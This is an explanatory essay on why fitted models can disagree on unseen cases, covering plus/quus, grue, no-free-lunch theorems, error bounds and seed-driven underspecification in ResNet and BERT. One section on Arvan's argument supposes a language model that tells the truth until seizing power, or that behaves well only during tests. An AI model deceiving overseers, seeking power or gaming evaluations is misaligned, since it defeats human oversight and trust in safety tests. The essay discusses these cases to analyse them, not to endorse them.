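# When a generalisation gap becomes a practical failure in learned systems

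## What does it mean to fit the data and leave unseen cases open?

Machine learning builds a computer system from examples. To make a program that recognises cats in photographs, engineers collect photographs with the right answer for each and run a procedure that adjusts the program until its answers closely match the recorded ones, rather than writing out what a cat looks like. Spam filters, speech recognisers and the large language models behind chatbots are all built using some version of this method. The examples are finite and people already have the answers to them, so what usually matters is how well the system handles the inputs it meets afterwards.

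More than one rule fits a finite set of examples. Two rules can give the same answer on every example but different answers on an input that nobody collected, and the examples alone do not settle which answer is right. Very often this harms nobody, but sometimes a system in use gives a wrong answer and somebody is harmed. Whether that happens depends partly on the rules and the data, and may also depend on what people had been told the system could do.

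### Training sets, tests and gaps

A *training set* is the finite collection of examples that engineers use to fit a system. An *unseen case* is any input not in the training set, whether it closely resembles the training examples or differs greatly from them. If a cat recogniser's training set includes a photo of a particular cat, another photo of that cat taken a moment later is an unseen case, and so is a pencil drawing of a lion.

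Engineers estimate performance on unseen cases with a *held-out test*, in which they set aside some of the collected examples before fitting and score the system on them afterwards. The *generalisation gap* is the difference between a system's performance on its training set and on unseen cases. If a system gets 99% of its training examples right and 91% of the held-out ones, its estimated gap is eight percentage points. When learning theorists use the term, they usually assume that the unseen cases come from the same source as the training examples. Without that assumption, the size of the gap depends on which unseen cases one counts.

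If every photograph in the collection came from one city's animal shelters, the held-out ones did too, so the test measures performance only on shelter cats. *Distribution shift* is a difference between training and use in how often each kind of input occurs. It may be slight, as when the share of kittens rises in spring, or it may introduce a kind of input that was absent from training.

A *consistent extension* is a rule for all inputs that gives the recorded answer on every training example. The *intended rule* is the consistent extension that the system's makers or users want it to follow. Both definitions are slightly idealised, since real training sets contain mislabelled examples and real systems get some of their training examples wrong. The idealisation is still useful because it sets aside the least interesting explanation of an error, which is that the system never fitted its examples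 properly.

### Plus and quus

The best-known example of two rules that fit the same record comes from a work in the philosophy of language, Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke drew its sceptical argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, but he did not claim to accept the conclusion or say that Wittgenstein would have approved of the wording.

Suppose that a person has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. There must be some such limit, since anyone has done only finitely many sums, and 57 is merely a convenient place to put it. The person now meets 68 + 57 for the first time, works it out, and answers 125. A sceptic objects. Perhaps, he suggests, the person never meant addition by "plus" and "+" at all, but a different function, which Kripke calls "quus" and writes with the sign ⊕:

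x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

If the person meant quus all along, then the answer to 68 + 57 that accords with past usage is 5, and 125 is a mistake. The sceptic concedes that this suggestion is wild and no doubt false, but asks what fact about the person's past makes it false. Past sums don't supply that fact, because each has the same answer under plus and quus, as 12 + 10 is 22 under both. The person also never decided in advance that 68 + 57 should be 125. Saying that one should apply the same function as before doesn't settle the matter, because the dispute is about which function that was. Kripke observes, in a passage reproduced in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, that he had given himself "only a finite number of examples" of the function.

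The past sums fit quus only if all the numbers added are below 57, as they are in Verheggen's restatement in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*. One earlier sum such as 57 + 1 = 58 would rule out quus, which gives 5 there, but not a similar function that departs from addition only once a number reaches 58.

The example applies to a learned system with little change. The whole numbers from 0 to 56 make 3,249 ordered pairs. If the training set is 1,000 of those pairs with their sums, plus and quus both give every recorded answer, so both are consistent extensions. Both rules also score 100% on a test of 500 of the remaining 2,249 pairs, so the estimated generalisation gap is zero for each. If the system is then used on numbers from 0 to 99, there are 9,000 pairs outside the training set. When addition is the intended rule, a system that follows quus gets 2,249 of them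 right, or about 25%. Its gap is therefore zero if the unseen cases stop at 56, but 75 percentage points if they go on to 99. A larger held-out test from the old range would not have revealed this, since the two rules agree on every pair in it.

Nelson Goodman (1955), in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, made an earlier form of the point with colours. Call a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The two generalisations disagree about the first emerald dug up after that date. Goodman's solution was to prefer "green" because it is better *entrenched*, meaning that people have actually used the word to make successful predictions. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and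 the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, remarks that philosophers have paid this solution surprisingly little attention.

Quus and grue are contrived, but less artificial rival rules are easy to find. Hillel, who writes the programming newsletter *Computer Things*, discusses a function specified only by examples, which seem to show it returning the largest number in a list. If the lists contain no negative numbers, the examples fit both a function that returns the largest number and one that returns the number furthest from zero. On the list 3, −4, 1, the first returns 3 and the second returns −4, and a programmer might sensibly want either. Hillel thinks little of counterexamples that depend on one arbitrary input, because working programmers are unlikely to meet such functions, and the same objection applies to quus. But a rule can be unlikely or of little use and still fit the examples.

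### Kripke's question and the learner's

Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it the case that a person meant one rule by "plus" and not another, and how that past meaning could determine what the person ought to say now. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* separates two senses in which 125 is the correct answer to 68 + 57. In the arithmetical sense, it is the sum of the two numbers, which the sceptic accepts. In the metalinguistic sense, it is the answer that fits what the person meant by "plus", and the sceptic doubts whether there is any fact about what the person meant. He raises this doubt even while granting the person a perfect memory and faultless arithmetic.

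Which rule a learned system will follow is an empirical question. A tester can type 68 + 57 into the finished system and read its answer. But there are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of numbers with twenty digits or fewer, too many to test, so testers can only predict the system's answers for most of them.

According to the dispositional view, a standard reply to Kripke, a person means addition by "+" if, in suitable conditions, they are disposed to answer any question of the form "x + y" with the sum. Kripke objects that people's dispositions are finite, that they include dispositions to make mistakes, and that they describe what a person will say, whereas the view has to explain what the person ought to say. Philosophers still argue over whether the view survives. The dispute does not arise for a learned system, because its users want to know how it is disposed to answer. The intended rule, which comes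 from outside the system, determines how it ought to answer.

Kripke rejects simplicity as an answer to his sceptic because it can help somebody choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but cannot supply the fact if there is none. For a learner, simplicity may be a good answer. If the training procedure favours simpler rules, and plus is simpler than quus by the procedure's measure, the system will tend to follow plus. Whatever makes a learner prefer one extension consistent with the data to another is its *inductive bias*. The past sums therefore don't have to determine the rule on their own, though a bias can also favour the wrong rule.

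The questions also differ in what they take as given. Guardo (2023), in *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein’s Challenge*, argues that most accounts misread Kripke's puzzle as a puzzle about new cases. Suppose that the person had met 68 + 57 many times and always said 125. The sceptic could still ask whether 125 fitted what the person intended, since what people do can differ from what they intend. If Guardo is right, old cases are as open as new ones. For a learner, however, the answers to old cases are stipulated. Once 68 + 57 = 125 is in the training set, a rule that gives 5 no longer fits the data, so the rules that do fit can disagree only on unseen cases.

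Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, bring the two questions together for language models, with the finite training data in place of the person's finite history of sums. They argue that success on a held-out test, or on a few selected distribution shifts, is not enough to establish that a model has acquired the rule. This seems right, and the arithmetic above is a small example of it. They also conclude that one should not expect a model to have learned rule-following behaviour from finite usage, but Kripke's argument does not support this stronger claim by itself. If a record fits both plus and quus, that is no evidence that a system fitted to it will follow quus. The system might follow plus or some third rule, and experiments on addition in language models are needed to find out which.

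A sceptic could also ask what fixes the rule that the makers intend. On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein answers by appealing to a community, whose members may say that a speaker means plus when the speaker's answers agree with theirs in enough cases. Something like this is enough for practical purposes. Everyone who buys a calculator agrees that 125 is right and 5 is wrong, and they don't need a theory of meaning to do so. But the makers have settled nothing for some inputs. Hillel mentions the case of finding the largest number in an empty list. A program might return zero or raise an error, and neither is wrong until somebody decides which is wanted.

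### Two conditions

Some unseen cases are not open in the way that 68 + 57 is. If 31 + 44 is missing from the training set, it is unseen, but plus and quus both make it 75. The *disagreement region* is the set of inputs on which at least two consistent extensions give different answers, and the *agreement region* is the set on which they all give the same answer. For a learner that can choose only between plus and quus, the disagreement region is every pair in which at least one number is 57 or more.

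Both regions depend on the learner's *hypothesis class*, the set of rules it is assumed or allowed to choose from. Suppose the class contains plus, quus and a third rule that returns 5 for 31 + 44 and the ordinary sum everywhere else. The third rule fits the training set as well as the other two, so including it moves 31 + 44 into the disagreement region without changing any training example. Showing how far the disagreement region can grow this way requires a proof.

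What people say the system is for also varies. Its *claimed competence* is the set of cases it is said to handle and the standard it is said to meet on them. Imagine two shops selling identical machines that follow quus and were trained on the same data. One shop labels the machine "adds whole numbers up to 50" and the other "adds whole numbers". The first label is true. The second is false, because it covers 68 + 57, for which the machines in both shops give 5.

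This suggests two conditions under which the generalisation gap might turn into a practical failure, meaning an error, judged by the intended rule, that costs something to a person who relied on the system or whom its answer affected:

1. Rules that fit the training set disagree on the case.
2. The case falls within the system's claimed competence.

The second customer's sum meets both conditions, but one example doesn't show that they are necessary or sufficient in general. If both are necessary, there should be no practical failures on cases where all the fitting rules agree, or on cases outside what the makers or sellers claimed. If they are jointly sufficient, every case that meets both should end in a practical failure. A single such case that the system gets right, or gets wrong without harm to anyone, would show that another condition is needed.

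## Is there always another rule that fits the same data?

If a system may follow any rule at all, then for every rule that fits the training set and every input outside it, another rule fits equally well but gives a different answer on that input. The second rule can copy the first everywhere else. It still fits because the changed input isn't among the training examples. This requires only that at least two answers are possible. The rule that returned 5 for 31 + 44 and the ordinary sum everywhere else is an example.

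With no restriction on the rules, then, the agreement region is just the training set, and the disagreement region is everything else.

### Eight bowls of oatmeal

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example small enough to list in full. A bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull in colour, and reeking or fresh-smelling, which makes eight kinds. A learner has to predict which kinds are tasty. In the paper, the learner knows the answer for six kinds. Suppose instead that it knows five: all four hot kinds are tasty, and the cold, dull, reeking kind is not.

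Each of the three remaining kinds may be tasty or not, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 labellings fit the five tastings. A short rule describes each labelling.

| A bowl is tasty if it is... | Cold, bright, fresh | Cold, bright, reeking | Cold, dull, fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | no | no | no |
| hot, or both bright and fresh | yes | no | no |
| hot, or both bright and reeking | no | yes | no |
| hot, or both dull and fresh | no | no | yes |
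| hot or bright | yes | yes | no |
| hot or fresh | yes | no | yes |
| hot, or either bright or fresh but not both | no | yes | yes |
| hot, bright or fresh | yes | yes | yes |

Every column has four yeses and four noes. All eight rules fit the data so far, and several are sensible. For example, "hot or fresh" is hardly a stranger rule for oatmeal than "hot".

Suppose the learner settles on "hot" and so predicts "no" for all three remaining kinds. It makes no errors if that is the true rule, one error under three of the other rules, two under another three, and three under the last. Its average over the eight rules is 1.5 errors out of 3, the same as guessing. A learner that settled on any other row would get the same tally, though from different rows. Tasting a sixth kind would cut the eight labellings to four, but these would still split two against two on each remaining kind.

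Twenty yes/no features give 1,048,576 possible inputs. If a training set labels 1,000 of them, 2 to the power of 1,047,576 labellings of the full set of inputs fit that data. On each unseen input, half of those labellings give "yes".

### An average over every possible target

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, turned this kind of count into a theorem about learning procedures. The theorem concerns *off-training-set error*, the error rate on inputs outside the training set, so a procedure gets no credit for remembering answers it has already received. The *target* is the true labelling of all inputs. For yes/no answers and the ordinary error rate, the theorem is:

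average, over all targets, of the expected off-training-set error = 1/2

This holds for every learning procedure and every size of training set that leaves some inputs unseen, provided that the choice of examples does not depend on the labels of the inputs left out. The average weights every possible target equally. For the oatmeal, the targets are all 256 ways of labelling the eight kinds of bowl, including those in which temperature, colour and smell have no intelligible connection with taste.

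Since every procedure has the same average, one that does better than another on some targets must do correspondingly worse on the rest. This is why people call the result a *no-free-lunch theorem*. Wolpert applies it to cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning procedures by scoring them on examples held back from fitting. Averaged over all targets, cross-validation performs the same as "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the procedure with the worst score. Wolpert's earlier *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* had already shown that a priori reasoning alone cannot link fit on the training set to error outside it. Anyone who fits a function to data and then uses it relies on some assumption about the physical world.

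How much this should worry anyone depends on whether it is reasonable to give every target equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object, as earlier critics had, that equal weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Under that assumption, the next label is still fifty-fifty however many examples a learner has seen, so all procedures do equally well.

Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, denies that the theorem assumes such a world. He regards the even average as a mathematical tool for comparing procedures. He also gives a version that averages over all possible weightings of the targets, which statisticians call *priors*. If one procedure beats another under some priors, it loses correspondingly under the others. So to favour a procedure, one has to propose a particular prior, because it isn't enough to observe that real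 targets are not all equally likely.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this only raises another question, why every prior should count equally, and they think the burden of proof is on Wolpert. They seem to be right about the equal weights, because nobody has given a good reason to adopt them. But Wolpert's point about particular priors still holds, and so does a weaker theorem that needs no weights: for any procedure that takes in only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another procedure does well. This theorem is enough to show that a learner must have an inductive bias, and that the bias will be wrong for some targets.

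### Do unseen cases differ much from test cases?

Baxter (1999), in *Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error*, thinks that the theorem has little to do with machine learning in practice. The theorem requires test inputs that never repeat a training input. A fixed source of test inputs can guarantee this for every possible training set only if it excludes every input that could have occurred in training. Baxter compares this to teaching a network to recognise faces by showing it handwritten characters. Engineers normally try to draw training and test cases from the same source, so the two can overlap and the theorem does not strictly apply. He adds that this is so even when there are so many possible inputs that a repeat almost never happens, because the theorem requires that repeats be impossible.

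Baxter is right about what the theorem requires of a fixed source, but the overlap between training and test cases reduces error very little by itself. Suppose that all targets still have equal weight, that training and test cases come from one source, and that a learner remembers every training answer perfectly. It gets all the repeats right, but it is still guessing on everything else and gets half of those cases right on average. If the chance of a repeat is *p*, its average error is (1 − *p*)/2. With *p* at one in a million, that is 49.99995%.

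The overlap is useful for a different purpose, which is to relate the error on unseen cases to the error that engineers ordinarily measure. Roos, Grünwald and colleagues, in *Generalization to Unseen Cases*, compare two quantities. The *i.i.d. error* is the chance that a rule gets a new case wrong when the case comes from the same source as the training set, repeats included. (The letters stand for "independent and identically distributed".) The off-training-set error is the same chance given that the new input is not in the training set. If *p* is again the chance that a new input repeats a training input, then

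i.i.d. error = *p* × (error on repeats) + (1 − *p*) × (off-training-set error)

and rearranging this gives

off-training-set error − i.i.d. error = *p* × (off-training-set error − error on repeats).

Both errors in the last bracket lie between 0 and 1, so the difference between off-training-set and i.i.d. error cannot be greater than *p*.

Nobody knows *p* exactly, but the training set contains evidence about it. A set of *n* examples has at most *n* distinct inputs, so *p* can't exceed the combined probability of the *n* likeliest inputs. If that combined probability were large, many of the examples would have come from those inputs, and some would have been repeats. So if there are few repeats, *p* is probably small. Roos and colleagues use this to derive an upper bound on *p* that holds with 95% confidence, and compute it for datasets from a public repository that researchers use to compare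 learning methods.

| Dataset | Examples | Repeated inputs | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 4,177 | none | 0.038 |
| Adult | 32,562 | 25 | 0.096 |
| Letter Recognition | 20,000 | 1,332 | 0.65 |
| Breast Cancer (Original) | 699 | 236 | 1.0 |

If a classifier has an i.i.d. error of 10% on each dataset, its error on unseen cases is at most 13.8% for Abalone and 19.6% for Adult, but the limit for Letter Recognition is 75%, which is nearly useless. A second inequality from Roos and colleagues gives tighter limits. Errors on unseen cases are only some of all the errors, so the off-training-set error is at most the i.i.d. error divided by 1 − *p*. This lowers the three limits to about 10.4%, 11.1% and 28.6%. Neither inequality gives a limit for Breast Cancer. A large bound shows only that there are too many repeats for this method to rule out a large gap between the two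 errors, not that the gap exists.

The bound holds for every rule at once and needs no assumption about which targets are likely. It is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem. If all targets were equally likely, held-out scores would nearly always be close to 50%, and the bound would correctly predict about 50% on unseen cases too. A held-out score of 90% gives information about one rule and one source of cases, which the theorem's average over all targets leaves out.

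The bound assumes that training and test cases come independently from the same distribution. It therefore doesn't cover a system that learned addition on numbers below 57 and then has to add numbers up to 99, however few repeats the training set contains. The bound also limits only the error rate, so if a classifier gets 11% of unseen cases wrong, the bound can't be used to identify which ones.

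### Restricting the rules

Picking out particular cases requires restricting the rules. Suppose a clinic records whether a dose of a medicine left the patient better off. The answer was "no" at doses of 1, 2 and 3, and "yes" at 7 and 8. A *threshold rule* gives "no" below some dose *t* and "yes" from *t* upwards. If the learner considers only threshold rules, the ones that fit the records have *t* above 3 and no higher than 7.

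These rules disagree about a dose of 5. With *t* = 4 the answer is "yes", and with *t* = 6 it is "no". They agree everywhere except between 3 and 7, so they all give "no" at 2.5 and "yes" at 12, although nobody has tried either dose. A new record can also determine the answer at other doses. If a dose of 5 turns out to help, the remaining rules disagree only between 3 and 5, and they all give "yes" at 6. When any function is allowed, a record at 5 determines the answer only at 5.

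Learning theory can put a figure on this advantage. Take a finite hypothesis class, and a procedure that picks whichever rule in the class makes the fewest errors on *n* training examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a version of a standard result: on average over training sets, the i.i.d. error of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most

√( ln(number of rules in the class) / 2*n* ).

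For whole-number doses from 1 to 100 there are 101 different threshold rules, so with 1,000 examples the excess error is at most 4.8 percentage points. For all possible labellings of twenty yes/no features, the same formula and number of examples give an excess error of about 19, which guarantees nothing because no error rate can exceed 1. The opposite procedure, which picks the rule with the most training errors, approaches the worst rule in the class just as quickly. If the chosen class contains both good and bad rules, there is a clear reason to prefer the procedure that picks the rule with the fewest training errors.

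But the guarantee compares the chosen rule with the best one in the class, and the best one may be poor. Suppose the medicine is poisonous in large amounts, so that the true answer turns back to "no" above 20. Every threshold rule that fits the records then wrongly gives "yes" at a dose of 25. The class is *misspecified*, meaning it contains no rule that is right everywhere. The clinic couldn't detect this error from its five records, which are all correct, or from disagreement among the fitting rules, which all give the same answer at 25.

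Allowing a wider class of rules makes it less likely that the true rule is left out, but it settles fewer cases. A more cautious analyst might allow rules with an upper limit as well as a lower one. Rules of this kind that fit the records disagree at 25, because the upper limit could be anywhere from 8 upwards, but they also disagree at 9, 12 and 15, where the threshold rules were right. If the analyst allows the answer to switch back and forth any number of times, every untried dose falls in the disagreement region, as in the unrestricted case.

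If a system fits its training set and then gets an unseen case wrong, its rule and the intended rule both fit the data but give different answers on that case. Disagreement among all the functions that fit the data is therefore necessary for a practical failure, but it is uninformative because it occurs on every unseen case, including those the system gets right. Disagreement within a class of rules is informative, since it occurs at 5 and not at 12. It isn't necessary for a failure, though, because at 25 the rules in the class all agree and the patient is still poisoned.

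An error would require disagreement within the class if the class were sure to contain both the intended rule and the rule the system follows, because wherever all the fitting rules agreed, the system's answer would match the intended one. Learners that answer only where all the fitting rules agree depend on this assumption. Disagreement within a class also does not guarantee an error. If the medicine really starts to work at 4.5, a system with its threshold at 4 still answers correctly at 5, in the middle of the disputed range.

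### What could a language model have learned?

The philosopher Marcus Arvan applies the unrestricted version of the argument to large language models. His opinion article for Scientific American, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Arvan, 2025), summarises his paper in the journal *AI & Society*. He claims to have proved that researchers can never reliably find out which function a language model has learned. If so, they can never reliably *align* one, that is, make it behave in accordance with human values.

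Arvan argues that people can give a model endlessly many prompts and uses, so the number of functions it might have learned is, for practical purposes, infinite. Researchers can test only a tiny part of this range. They can simulate giving a model control of critical infrastructure, for instance, but that differs from actually giving it control. Arvan compares the function "tell humans the truth" with one that tells humans the truth until gaining power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and lies after that. Every observation before the date fits both. He thinks studying a model's internal workings doesn't help, because that also produces only finite evidence. He concludes that safety tests can at best give an illusion of safety, and that people will have to control AI much as they control each other, with police, armies and social incentives.

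The date in the example has since passed without any model taking power, which eliminates that particular rival rule. But the same rule with a later date fits the data, so the argument still holds.

The logical core of Arvan's argument is correct. A rule that fits the data can always be changed on one unseen input, and here that input lies in the future. If knowing which function a model has learned means having evidence that excludes every alternative, no finite set of tests will provide that knowledge. But the same is true of everything people learn from experience. A person's record of honesty also fits "honest until next Tuesday". Arvan's own remedy relies on the expectation that deterrents will keep working as they have in the past. If finite evidence can support that expectation about people, it is unclear why it could never support one about a language model. People may be easier to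 predict, but showing that would require evidence about people and models, not just the number of possible functions.

The claim about internal workings is also weaker than the claim about tests. A programmer who opened up a calculator that follows quus would find the instruction that makes it depart from addition, even if nobody had ever seen it give a wrong answer. Two deterministic programs that give different answers to the same input can't be identical inside. So the numbers stored in a trained network, together with the software that runs it, determine which function it computes. Identifying that function is very hard for networks as large as today's language models, but the difficulty comes from their size and complexity, not from the fact that many functions fit the same answers.

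### Likely rules and assumed classes

Arvan also emphasises that there are infinitely many misaligned functions, but their combined probability could still be small. If the first has a probability of 0.5%, the next 0.25%, the next 0.125% and so on, the total is 1%. Whether the real total is nearer 1% or 60% depends on what training tends to produce.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give evidence that weighting all targets equally is badly wrong for real data. They use *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. For a random string of yes/no labels, the chance that any program at least 20 bits shorter than the string can produce it is less than one in 500,000. So if all targets were equally likely, nearly every set of labels could barely be compressed, and on a large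 enough set no classifier of limited size could do much better than guessing.

Goldblum and colleagues tested real labels by compressing them with trained networks. If a network assigns high probability to the right labels, the compressed file needs few extra bits to correct its predictions. The file must also include the compressed network and the code for unpacking it. Even so, the total was well below the length of the plain list of labels on most of the tabular datasets they tried and on two standard collections of small images. They could therefore reject, with very high confidence, the hypothesis that the image labels were drawn uniformly at random from all possible labellings. They also report that neural networks favour simple patterns, in some cases even before training.

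A bias towards simplicity is a good reply to rules with arbitrary dates. "Tell the truth" has a shorter description than "tell the truth until a certain midnight", so the bias favours the first, as it would favour plus over quus. It is a weaker reply to exceptions that training might encourage. Arvan claims that language models can recognise tests and adjust their answers to satisfy the experimenters. The rule "behave well during tests" is short, and it fits every test result that "behave well" does. Goldblum and colleagues compressed labels for images and tables, so their results can't show how likely such a rule is.

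Sterkenburg and Grünwald offer a different reply to the no-free-lunch theorems that also applies to Arvan's argument. The theorems assume that a learning procedure takes only data as input. Many standard procedures also need the user to supply a hypothesis class, as the clinic's analyst did with the threshold rules. It makes little sense to ask whether such a procedure works in general, but we can ask whether it does well given the class. The square-root bound shows that picking the rule with the fewest errors does. On this view, Arvan is expecting a conclusion to be justified by data alone, which is impossible for any method in any science. If engineers had good grounds for thinking that a language model had learned some function from a limited class, a finite number of tests could narrow down which function it was.

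The class then needs its own justification, since the mistake at 25 came from assuming the wrong class. A pharmacologist may have reasons to expect a threshold, but those reasons come from earlier studies that made their own assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this, and say that the demand for justification soon leads out of machine learning and into the old philosophical problem of what justifies any inference from past to future.

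They also single out deep learning, the method behind language models, as a hard case for their own view. A large neural network can represent practically any continuous function, so the class of functions available to it rules out almost nothing. Billions of different settings of the network may fit the training set perfectly. The settings it ends up with depend on the training procedure, which changes them in small steps. Where deep learning works well, this procedure seems to arrive at unusually simple solutions. Nobody can write down a narrow class for such a network in advance and then check it, as one could with the doses. Any grounds for expecting one fitting rule rather than another have to come from studying trained networks.

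## Do equally accurate trained models disagree in practice?

Researchers can find out which rules a network might learn by training it several times and comparing the results. The network's adjustable numbers, called its *weights*, start at random values, and training usually goes through the examples in random order. A computer produces this randomness from a single number, the *random seed*. Changing the seed does not change the data, the network's design or the training procedure, and nothing about the task makes one seed a better choice than another. If two seeds give models with equal held-out scores that behave differently on a new kind of input, the choice between their rules was arbitrary.

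D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name, *underspecification*, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, which the Journal of Machine Learning Research published in 2022. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. The paper distinguishes this from a more familiar cause of failure, in which models score better on held-out data by using a feature that doesn't help elsewhere. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin that they think is cancerous. If the ink appears in the training photographs, it helps predict the diagnosis, so a model that uses it scores better on held-out photographs than one that ignores it. Every successful training run should then pick up the ink, and every resulting model should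 do worse on unmarked skin. With underspecification, some of the models may do well on the new cases, but their held-out scores don't show which ones.

### Fitting the start of an epidemic

The simplest example in the paper has only two numbers to fit. In a standard model of an epidemic, *β* is the rate at which an infected person infects others, and *D* is the average number of days for which that person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows each day at the rate

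*β* − 1/*D*.

Case counts from the first few weeks determine this rate, but not the two numbers behind it. If the rate is 10% a day, *β* = 0.15 with *D* = 20 fits the counts, because 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10, and so does *β* = 1.1 with *D* = 1. The forecasts differ enormously later on. In this model, the share of the population infected at the peak is

1 − (1 + ln *βD*)/*βD*,

which is about 30% if *D* is 20 and 0.4% if *D* is 1. In a city of a million people, that means either 300,000 people infected at once or about 4,300.

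D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic from this model and fitted *β* and *D* to its early stages, using a procedure that improves an initial guess at *D* step by step. Different initial guesses led to very different forecasts. Misspecification did not cause the disagreement, because the hypothesis class contained the true rule. Epidemiologists deal with this problem by using other evidence, such as how long patients carry the virus, to narrow down *D*.

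### Photographs, retinas and skin

The researchers couldn't write down the rival rules for large networks, so they sampled them by retraining each system several times. They checked that the held-out scores were nearly equal, then ran *stress tests*, which use inputs chosen to reveal behaviour that the ordinary test misses.

For image recognition they used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, changing only the seed. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on another huge collection of images, and *fine-tuned* it (trained it further) on ImageNet in 30 separate runs. These runs differed in the seed and in how the researchers chose the starting values of the new weights. One stress test applied heavy artificial damage to the held-out photographs. Another, ObjectNet, consists of photographs of familiar objects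 in varied positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy across copies, with the standard deviation in percentage points in brackets.

| Test | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photographs | 75.9 (0.11) | 86.2 (0.09) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
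| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated photographs as on undamaged ones. On the pixelated photographs, accuracies within two standard deviations of the average ranged from about 15% to 24.5%. The copies that scored best on undamaged photographs were not reliably the best on damaged ones. But the seed mattered much less for changes in brightness and for ObjectNet, so the severity of underspecification can differ greatly between kinds of new input.

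Some spread would appear even if every copy were equally good, because any finite test contains images that a particular copy happens to get right or wrong. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, worked out how much. Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times, changing only the seed. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points. If a run's error on one image had nothing to do with its errors on the others, chance alone would give a standard deviation of 0.145. The remainder,

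√(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.03 points,

is an estimate of how much the runs differ in true accuracy on images from the same source. A simpler check gave the same impression. The quarter of runs that scored best on one half of the test images did only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

On ordinary cases, then, different seeds usually give models of almost equal quality. Jordan found larger differences with one unstable procedure for fine-tuning a language model, and also when the kind of input changed. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the same method gave a standard deviation in true accuracy of 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches. The spread in the table for pixelated photographs is also far too large to be due to chance. With 50,000 images in ImageNet's held-out set, independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.22 points, but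 the observed figure is 2.4.

The medical results are less clear-cut, partly because the tests were smaller. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, then tested them on a type of camera absent from training. The copies' scores varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test. But the new-camera test had only 287 photographs, against 3,712 in the ordinary test, and that difference alone could make the spread between copies roughly 3.6 times as wide. The researchers concluded from a statistical test that sample size did not easily explain the difference in spread (one-sided *p* = 0.007). They also checked how closely two copies' risk estimates matched the actual rate of disease. The match was nearly identical for both copies on the four familiar camera types but clearly different on the new one.

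Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier gave weaker evidence. The researchers grouped the ordinary test photographs by skin type, on a scale from palest to darkest, and checked whether accuracy varied more between copies on each type than on random groups of photographs of the same size. It did for type IV (798 photographs, *p* = 0.03), but the *p*-values for types II, III and V were 0.29, 0.54 and 0.42. Even if skin type made no difference, four independent tests would give at least one *p*-value of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time. The researchers call these results exploratory, which seems right.

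### One hundred copies of BERT

A similar experiment on language came slightly earlier. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples. On held-out sentence pairs from the same collection, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

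The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs designed to catch models that check only whether the sentences share their words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" contains the same words as "The lawyer visited the doctor", but neither implies the other. On pairs like this, where guessing would score 50%, the copies scored between 0% and 66%, with an average of 19%. A score of 0% means that a copy treated shared words as proof every time. Even the best copies had not reliably learned to tell who visited whom.

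*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who examined the weights of the same 100 models. Training error can be pictured as a landscape in which each setting of the weights is a place and the error is its height. The copies that did relatively well on such sentences lay in one basin, and the copies that failed lay in another. This suggests that the seed led training to different kinds of solution, not just to slightly noisy versions of the same one.

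D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT. They trained it from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. The random seeds at both stages affected the stress test results. The researchers also measured how far models relied on stereotypes, by correlating each model's preference for "he" or "she" in a given job with the share of women in that job. In one group of 100 models, which identified the person a pronoun referred to, this correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, although all the models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on ordinary text. The correlation had almost no relation to accuracy. A model could therefore rely less on the stereotype without losing accuracy, but the training procedure didn't favour such models.

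### 278 models of a map

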